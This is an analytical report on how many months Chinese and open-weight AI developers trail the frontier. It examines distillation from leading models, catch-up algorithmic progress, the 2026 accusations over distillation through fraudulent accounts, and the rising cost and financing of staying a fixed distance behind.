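The three Kimi models were all between five and six months behind, but this is only weak evidence of a steady lag, because the uncertainty in a single score is much larger than the differences between them. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2 points, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. GLM-5.1 shows even more clearly how much a small change in score can affect the lag. It scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5, and matching GPT-5 would have shortened its lag by at least two months.

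The record therefore fits a roughly constant lag better than it fits any trend. For general ability, most strict counts since 2025 fall between four and eight months. Followers look closer on public coding and agent tests, and further away on private tests. The lag could be growing or shrinking by a month or two a year without anyone knowing. For 2026, the evidence of narrowing is slightly stronger than that of widening, because both the British cyber results and the forward measure suggest narrowing, but neither has enough data to establish it.

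The measurements do rule out some larger changes in the lag. If the best open-weight developers had fallen behind as fast as a constant-budget developer does under the illustrative growth factors, their lag would have grown from about four months in January 2025 to about fifteen by the end of 2026. None of the measurements comes close to that.

The lag was stable for the followers as a group, but the leader among them kept changing. The best Chinese model came from Alibaba in July 2025, DeepSeek in December and Moonshot in January 2026.

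## How much of a follower's progress comes from the leader

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to use it about four times as efficiently to stay only four months behind. If the follower's own research produces this efficiency, the follower keeps it whatever the leader does, and might one day take the lead. It can also hold its place at little expense by copying the leader, but there is less left to copy as it gets closer, and it falls further behind if the leader cuts off access.

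The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much further the follower would fall behind if copying stopped. If copying had supplied the whole fourfold advantage, the lag would grow from 4 months to about 10. If copying had supplied a factor of two and the follower's own work the other factor of two, the lag would grow to about 7 months. In either case, the lag would grow once and then stay constant, provided the follower's spending kept pace.

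Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient. It can invent better methods faster than the leader does, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models. Only the first could put it ahead of the leader, although catching up through the other two makes it easier to overtake the leader later.

Ho doubts that followers are better inventors than leaders. DeepSeek has produced notable methods, including GRPO, a technique for training models by trial and error. But modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and leaders can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. If Ho is right, a follower that is four times as efficient as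 the leader probably owes most of that efficiency to the leader.

### Ideas, staff and the knowledge that something works

Ideas reach followers through publications, researchers who change jobs, and gossip. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. Chinese developers build on one another's work more deliberately, which he thinks helps breakthroughs spread faster among them.

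Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done, even when the leader doesn't explain how. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, used about half as much compute by his rough estimate, but it was clearly less accurate, scoring 80% on a standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

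Leaders also get ideas from outside, by reading the academic literature, studying open models and hiring from universities and smaller companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. When both sides adopt a method, the ratio between them doesn't change. Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% if other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The estimate is hard to translate into compute, but it doesn't suggest that ideas alone could make up for a tenfold deficit.

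The 10-month lag of a follower with no efficiency advantage already assumes that it has all the leader's methods. Copied ideas can make a follower as efficient as the leader, but they can't easily make it four times as efficient. (They might help somewhat beyond that, since a follower can skip experiments that the leader has already done.)

### How distillation works

Distillation can help a follower more than using the leader's methods alone, because the follower also uses the results of the leader's training. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

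In the original version of the technique, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. An outside company usually sees only the text that the teacher writes. In that case, only the token that the teacher chose counts, and the loss becomes −log p_student(chosen token). This is the same loss that developers use in ordinary training, but the text now comes from a stronger model. Each token carries less information than the full set of probabilities would, so the student needs more examples.

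A follower writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and reuse it.

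The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and training rewards the student for good grades. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's text.

### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the results show how much ability a student keeps as it gets smaller. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, and MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems. (R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the table counts only those.)

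| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, it does little better than chance. Testing it only on MATH would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability it kept. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

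DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for this, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10^20 operations for the 32-billion-parameter student. That is around one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Distillation gave the student reasoning skills with very little extra compute, but it did not reduce the far larger amount needed for pre-training, which Alibaba had already done.

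Ho estimates the overall compute saving by comparing the students with models that reached the same scores without a teacher. The students needed several times less pre-training compute to match those models on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH. He is suspicious of a saving that varies so much between two tests, so he also looks for models that did well across many tests.

Olmo 3, from Lambert's institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

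Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A follower needs an efficiency advantage of about that size to stay four months behind, and a smaller one (2.6-fold) to stay six months behind. Distillation could therefore account for a follower's entire efficiency advantage. The similarity of the two estimates doesn't prove that it does, since both are rough and Ho's combines savings in data with savings in parameters.

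Distilled models may also look better on tests than they are in general use, because developers can target particular benchmarks when they collect the teacher's answers. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. If followers' models have the same weakness, distillation shortens their measured lag more than their real one. That would fit the longer lags found on private tests.

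Copying answers is also a poor way to learn long tasks. A model that writes and tests software over several hours has to recover from its own mistakes, and developers usually teach this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many times and training rewards success. Followers still need compute and practice environments for that. Lambert thinks that distillation explains a large part of how open models have kept up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows.

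### How fast a known capability gets cheaper

Distillation, copied ideas and the follower's own inventions all reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. The yearly reduction is called *catch-up algorithmic progress*. If the first model at some level took 10^25 operations, and a year later another developer matches it with 10^24, catch-up progress was tenfold. The factor q in the lag formula instead measures how much improved methods help the leader go beyond what anyone has done.

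A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher listed each model that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

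A comparison within one company gives a similar answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 40 a year.

Epoch AI's researchers have published much lower estimates of algorithmic progress, of about 3 and about 6 times a year. The figure of 3 covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning training altogether. The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Ho and colleagues fitted

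capability = k × log(training compute) + b

and counted the rise in b over time as algorithmic progress. They had to estimate k from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. They also left out models that they knew were distilled, because they wanted to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. For a follower's lag it makes more sense to include distilled models, since followers really do train on other models' outputs. When Ho and colleagues tried a direct method much like the MIRI researcher's, they got anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and considered the method unreliable.

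Readers criticised the MIRI estimate for the same reason. Its results for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic also argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability, made later models look too efficient. When the researcher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that these two models did not drive the result but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained towards the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which the estimate doesn't count.

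The critic and the researcher ended up with similar estimates of how much less compute it would take to match a certain DeepSeek model a year later. The critic predicted about 13 times less, and the researcher predicted 20 times less. Both thought that a reduction of 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up.

The result for a follower depends heavily on the choice of estimate. The table applies four estimates to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

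| Catch-up progress per year | Time to match a past frontier model if the follower's compute stays constant | Lag if its compute grows 4.9 times a year, like the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

The two higher estimates give lags of five to six months, close to the lags from strict counts for the best Chinese models in 2026. This match is weaker support than it looks, because a follower's quick release counts both as a short lag and as fast catch-up progress. Leaders rarely disclose their training compute, so the MIRI data leave out most closed models, and many of the efficient models in the data are the followers' own. Still, the table shows why a follower can stay close with a tenth of the compute even if q is only 3 at the frontier.

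### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others were using disguised forms of distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

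The table converts the exchanges into tokens at about 10,000 per exchange, as Lambert suggests, and compares the results with the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Compared with the R1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4× |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9× |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33× |

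Moonshot and MiniMax would have had more than enough data to improve the later stages of their models' training. According to Anthropic, they mostly wanted data on coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, a follower can start using a leader's new model within a day of its release.

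Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check those records. The post also doesn't show how much the companies' models improved from collecting Claude's answers. MiniMax collected almost four times as much as Moonshot, yet the Chinese models that set new highs on the ECI in the first seven months of 2026 came from Moonshot and Zhipu AI. The amount of copied data therefore doesn't determine which follower does best.

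The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that researchers disputed US claims that the model depended on distillation, citing the lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations. Moonshot denied the claims and attributed the improvement to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true, since a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on another model's answers.

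In July, Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). In September, several US agencies published a joint advisory about Chinese distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

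People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, NDTV reports. Each side has an interest in its answer, because if distillation is the main reason, the export controls on chips haven't failed and Chinese companies deserve less credit.

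### What happens when leaders restrict access

Refusing to sell to followers has not worked. Anthropic didn't offer Claude commercially in China when it made its accusations, but Chinese developers got access through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says that when it closed one account, another took its place.

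Leaders have since tried to detect this collection by looking for large numbers of similar prompts across accounts. They also try to make the answers less useful by hiding the model's full reasoning, so that a follower gets the solution without the steps that led to it. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. Chip controls may also make distillation harder, because a follower needs some minimum amount of compute to train on what it collects, as Anthropic argues in its policy paper.

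The most direct evidence that restrictions slow a follower down concerns Zhipu AI, which planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The same person said that new US limits on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account of one model, and nobody has separated the effects of the two causes.

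It also doesn't fit well with what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA. He expects the measures against distillation to hurt intermediate releases first, because these refine an existing model, and the limits on computing to hurt flagship models, which need large new pre-training runs. That makes sense given what distillation saves. But the delayed GLM-5.5 is a flagship, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and in the same month Zhipu released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.4 might have been better with more of Claude's answers, or Zhipu might have collected enough of them earlier.

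The measured lags don't yet show any damage either. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the frontier on 3 December, two months after OpenAI's accusation. However, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gap comes from a test recently added to the index, which measures how often models make things up.

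Examples that a follower collected before the restrictions remain useful for training afterwards, though they contain nothing from the leader's newer models. A follower's first releases after the restrictions may therefore look normal. The better test will be models whose developers began collecting data only after the defences of autumn 2026 were in place.

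## What it costs to hold a position behind the frontier

Even a follower that copies a great deal has to train its own models, and the cost depends on the position it wants to hold. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on its models this year. In three years, it could aim to have a model only as good as today's, get the best model it can for the same $100 million, or stay as many months behind the frontier as it is now. The table gives the cost of each aim, using the illustrative growth factors.

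| Year | Fixed level of capability | Fixed budget | Fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $24 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5.7 million | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.35 million | $100 million | $4.3 billion |

By the third year, keeping a fixed lag costs over 3,000 times as much as staying at a fixed level. A fixed budget falls between the two. The developer's spending stays stable, but its lag grows by almost six months a year.

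A developer that chooses the fixed lag spends $5.9 billion over the next three years, almost three-quarters of it in the third. It can therefore keep pace for a while at moderate cost and give up later. The fact that followers have kept up so far is weak evidence about whether they can afford the next two years.

### Why AI gets cheaper while keeping up gets dearer

A dollar buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year, so the price of reaching any fixed level falls fast. But to keep a fixed lag, a follower has to increase its effective compute as fast as the leader does, by a factor of 14.7 a year. Its costs therefore rise by a factor of 14.7 / 4.2 = 3.5 a year, the same rate as the leader's spending.

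Better chips and methods don't reduce the cost of keeping a fixed lag, because the leader gets them too. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, reaching today's level in the third year would cost only about $170,000, but keeping the fixed lag would still cost $4.3 billion.

Waiting does earn the follower a discount. With equal methods, a follower that reaches some level twelve months after the leader pays 24% of what the leader paid for it. Since the leader has raised its spending 3.5-fold in the meantime, the follower's bill is only 7% of the leader's current one. Each month closer to the frontier costs about 25% more, so a follower that wants to cut its lag from six months to three has to roughly double its budget, and then keep it doubled in every later year. (Distillation makes all of these bills smaller, but they still grow at the same rate.)

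People who say that AI is getting cheaper often mean the price of using it. MIT FutureTech's *The Price of Progress* estimates that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, a task that costs a customer $100 today will cost between 10 and 80 cents in three years. Epoch AI found a slower decline, with the price per token at equal performance falling more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

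A follower also sells at those prices. A developer that trained one good model and then stopped would see the market price of that level of capability fall by 55% to 68% within six months. Its own running costs would also fall as chips improved, but it would miss the savings from training smaller models to do the same work. Aiming for a fixed level is therefore a poor plan for a company that depends on selling access, though it is sensible for someone who wants to use a model.

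Customers' total bills can rise even as prices fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are plummeting but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. The cost of staying a fixed distance behind the frontier rises for a different reason, and would rise even if usage stayed flat.

### How fast the bill has grown

The fixed-lag column depends entirely on how fast the leader's spending grows. The standard historical estimate is from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). They priced the final training runs of 45 models, each in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Counting energy and wear on the hardware, they found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval: 2.0 to 3.1). At cloud rental prices, the costs were about twice as high and grew by a factor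 of 2.6 a year. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher, at 3.5 times a year. The two estimates cover different years and models, so the difference doesn't prove that growth has accelerated, but a follower planning its budget should give more weight to the recent one. Total compute spending has recently grown faster than 3.5 times a year at one of the two leading companies and more slowly at the other.

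| Yearly growth of the leader's spending | Where the figure comes from | Cost of a fixed lag in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | Cottier and colleagues, final runs since 2016 | $1.4 billion |
| 3× | Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending | $2.7 billion |
| 3.5× | Epoch AI, training costs | $4.3 billion |
| 4× | Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending | $6.4 billion |

Anthropic's accounts show that the worked example is plausible. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A follower with a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget would have spent $43 million in 2023 and would now have to spend about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has commitments of about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

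### What the headline training cost leaves out

When a developer or a journalist gives the cost of a model, the figure usually covers only the final training run. Analysts estimate it from the number of operations:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips, which can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. A developer might get 25% of that speed in the early stages of training and pay $2 per hour for each chip. A run of 10^25 operations would then take 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. Within Denain and Wu's plausible ranges (15% to 35% of peak speed, and $1.50 to $3 an hour), the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

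Denain and Wu found that the final training run made up only a small part of research compute spending at three companies. They could include MiniMax and Zhipu AI because both had to disclose this spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The approximate split in dollars is as follows.

| | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $480 million | $27 million | $32 million |
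| All other research compute | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |
| Other research compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $7.10 | $3.40 |

Denain and Wu don't break down the other research compute, so it isn't clear how much went to experiments and how much to synthetic data or abandoned models.

MiniMax's $3.40 figure is weak evidence that followers save on exploration, because it depends heavily on a guess about the cost of one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put that cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million.

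The figures for Zhipu AI mainly cover the fees it paid to outside computing providers and leave out the cost of research hardware it owns, so its true spending on exploration could be higher. But experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing than of the spending.

Even if followers save on exploration by copying, the cost of staying a fixed distance behind the frontier still rises 3.5-fold a year under the illustrative factors. If Zhipu AI could skip half its exploration, its research compute bill would fall by 44%, but would return to its original level in less than six months. If it could skip all exploration and pay only for final runs, the bill would return to that level after 20 months.

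Research compute is only part of what a developer spends. Cottier and colleagues examined four older models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, counting their equity. Epoch AI later broke down the total spending of three companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Zhipu AI, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
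| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Running models for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.20 | $5.90 | $11.60 |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections, so it is less certain than the other two.

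Together, this table and Denain and Wu's shares put final training runs at about 7% of Zhipu AI's total spending and about 10% of MiniMax's. As a rough rule, a follower that says it trained a model for $10 million may well spend $100 million to $140 million in total for every $10 million of such runs.

### How far apart the budgets are

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but the breakdown shows a smaller gap in research. With the two Chinese companies' figures scaled up to a full year, Anthropic spent about 7 times as much as the pair on research compute and about 39 times as much on running models for customers.

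The research compute budget matters more for the lag than the total compute budget, and the followers are less far behind on it. Zhipu AI had about an eleventh of Anthropic's research compute budget, and MiniMax had about a twenty-second. Much of Anthropic's remaining advantage is in computing that customers pay for, which helps indirectly because the revenue funds further research.

Investment figures for whole countries are further apart. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If compute were split in the same proportion, 23 to 1, the lag formula would put Chinese developers 14 months behind, about twice as far as most measurements do.

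Part of the explanation is that private investment figures miss a lot of Chinese spending. Stanford HAI warns that they probably understate the total because they leave out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in industries it favours. They also exclude what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on AI out of their own profits. On the American side, a large share of the money goes to companies that don't train frontier models.

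### How followers pay

**Revenue.** Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Chinese start-ups earn much less. Evli, a Finnish asset manager, puts the revenues of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI on the order of a billion dollars, compared with annualised revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic in July and $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Evli cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, rose from around 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. But Chinese developers charge much less, and anyone can host their open-weight models.

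Zhipu AI is the strongest evidence that a trailing developer can fund itself from its own revenue. Its revenue grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan (about $140 million), while its research spending rose by about a third. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that sales of access to its models grew more than 28-fold and made up 86.5% of revenue. By August, the company's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had reached $1.6 billion.

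That is more than twice the roughly $640 million a year that Zhipu AI spends on research, but the company also has to pay for the computing its customers use. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was 252 million yuan, or 26% of revenue (杨, 2026, *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*). At that margin, sales of $1.6 billion would leave about $420 million, two-thirds of the present research budget. Zhipu AI would need 3.5 times that budget a year later to hold a fixed lag under the illustrative factors.

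Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) describes staying in China's top tier as increasingly expensive. Zhipu AI's half-year revenue was about 30% below analysts' forecasts, and Bloomberg's analysts think its loss could grow in 2026 as it moves towards cloud services with lower margins. J.P. Morgan is more hopeful and reports that analysts expect an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard.

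Zhipu AI's modest spending growth is also hard to reconcile with the cost argument, because its mid-2026 models were still only about six months behind the frontier by most counts. Its spending on compute may have grown faster than its total research budget, or it may have used cheaper methods. Half a year of accounts is too little data to choose between these explanations.

MiniMax relies much more on outside money. Its half-year results, published in August, show that it spent $296.9 million on research and development, 2.4 times as much as a year earlier, mainly because it rented more computing for training (MiniMax, 2026). Its gross profit was $20.8 million, or 7% of that spending. Its adjusted loss of $293.0 million was larger than its loss for all of 2025, which was $250.9 million (MiniMax, 2026).

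If MiniMax's compute spending has grown as fast as its research costs, it is nearly keeping pace with the frontier, falling behind by less than two months a year according to the lag formula. It is unclear how long MiniMax can keep increasing its spending at that rate.

MiniMax held $1.32 billion at the end of June. In July it raised another HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) by selling shares and bonds, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half as AI*. How long this money lasts depends far more on how fast its losses grow than on how large they are now.

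| Growth of MiniMax's yearly loss | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2032 |
| 2.4× a year, like its research costs | Spring 2028 |
| 3.5× a year, the illustrative cost of a fixed lag | End of 2027 |

These dates assume that MiniMax raises no more money and that its revenue doesn't catch up with its costs. The second assumption is pessimistic, since revenue almost quadrupled in a year. But with an 18% gross margin, MiniMax's revenue would have to grow much faster than its costs for a long time before the company could pay for its own research. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI say they don't plan to make a profit in the foreseeable future.

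Trailing developers owned by large companies don't need to raise money for each new model, and they can recover the cost indirectly through cloud services and advertising. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it used only Chinese-made chips.

How long a parent company will keep funding AI work still depends on its main business. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also develops the Kling video model, lost 959 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of 4.5 billion yuan a year earlier. RTTNews' *Kuaishou Technology Slips To Loss In Q3* (2026) attributes the loss to lower revenue and higher operating expenses. The company expects further pressure in the fourth quarter, partly from its investment in Kling and other AI work. Kuaishou can still afford this more easily than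 a start-up, since its revenue that quarter was about 33 times Zhipu AI's for half a year. But managers whose advertising sales are falling may find it hard to defend a budget that has to rise 3.5-fold a year.

Governments can pay for AI for reasons other than profit. Stanford HAI finds that state-backed investment in AI supercomputers is rising as more countries seek control over their own AI. China's guidance funds are a larger example, though nobody has published a reliable total for their spending on language models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the state may push harder for advanced AI. A state that saw staying close to the frontier as a matter of security could spend $4 billion a year on it, which no Chinese start-up could do from its present revenue.

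### Followers that change their aim

A developer that can't afford to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier can stay in business by competing on price. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says long-term competition is about delivering intelligence to more people at lower cost, as well as building stronger models. Epoch AI similarly suggests that Chinese developers in general may be settling on a different combination of capability and low price rather than racing for the frontier. If so, a growing lag would reflect a choice about what to sell, and a developer could survive even as its models fell further behind each year.

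Meta moved from open models towards closed ones. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models were the way forward, partly because outside developers would help improve Meta's own. Within two years, the company had reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a large open-weight model, in favour of a closed one. Its next flagship was closed at launch, though Meta said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models.

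Meta is not short of money, and Ho doesn't claim that cost drove the decision. He lists business incentives alongside government strategy and the beliefs of chief executives. Still, a developer that publishes its weights lets every hosting company sell the model, and the more the model cost to build, the more the developer gives up. As keeping up gets more expensive, more followers could decide to keep their best models closed.

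### If the leaders run short of money

Frontier developers also depend on outside financing, so the growth that makes a fixed lag so expensive could slow if that financing runs short. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that this is unlikely in the near term, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt financing.

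About $34.5 billion of the financing pays for Google-designed AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with similar support from Google. Anthropic therefore didn't need the cash in advance, because a believable promise to pay rent was enough.

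This is good evidence that a leader can borrow on a large scale, but it covers only one company during a period of very fast revenue growth. The borrowing also moves some of the risk to suppliers whose finances are getting tighter. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

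Even if the leaders had unlimited credit, the supply of chips would limit their growth. ClawdBytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI's research, reports that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's spending keeps tripling every year and chips improve at their recent pace, its compute will grow about 4.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, OpenAI would need all the world's AI computing power sometime in 2029. Its spending growth has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up a great deal.

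If the leader's compute grew only as fast as chip sales, its spending would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The costs of a follower six months behind would keep rising at the old rate for six months, from $100 million to $187 million a year, because it would still be repeating what the leader did before the slowdown. Its costs would then rise at the new rate, and by the third year it would be paying about $700 million, compared with $4.3 billion at the old rate. If leaders stopped raising their budgets altogether, the follower's costs would level off at $187 million a year.

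A lower cost of following the frontier helps a company only if it can still raise the money. A shortage of only the very largest loans would hurt leaders most. But if investors lost confidence in AI companies generally, start-ups that depend on new capital would be in trouble first. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July 2026 was well above its compute spending of nearly $40 billion a year. By contrast, without new investors, MiniMax would have had to cut its research spending by more than 90% to live on its gross profit.

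## What happens to the lag when the frontier speeds up, slows or stops

The frontier will slow down if the leaders run short of money or chips, and it could speed up if AI takes over more of their research. A faster frontier shortens the lag in months for a follower that keeps up by holding a fixed share of the leader's compute, but it can lengthen the lag for one that keeps up by borrowing from the leader.

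### A follower with a fixed share of the leader's compute

Under the illustrative growth factors, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10.3 months behind, because the leader takes that long to multiply its effective compute by ten. If both developers' methods began to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, the leader's effective compute would grow 44-fold a year and the lag would fall to 7.3 months.

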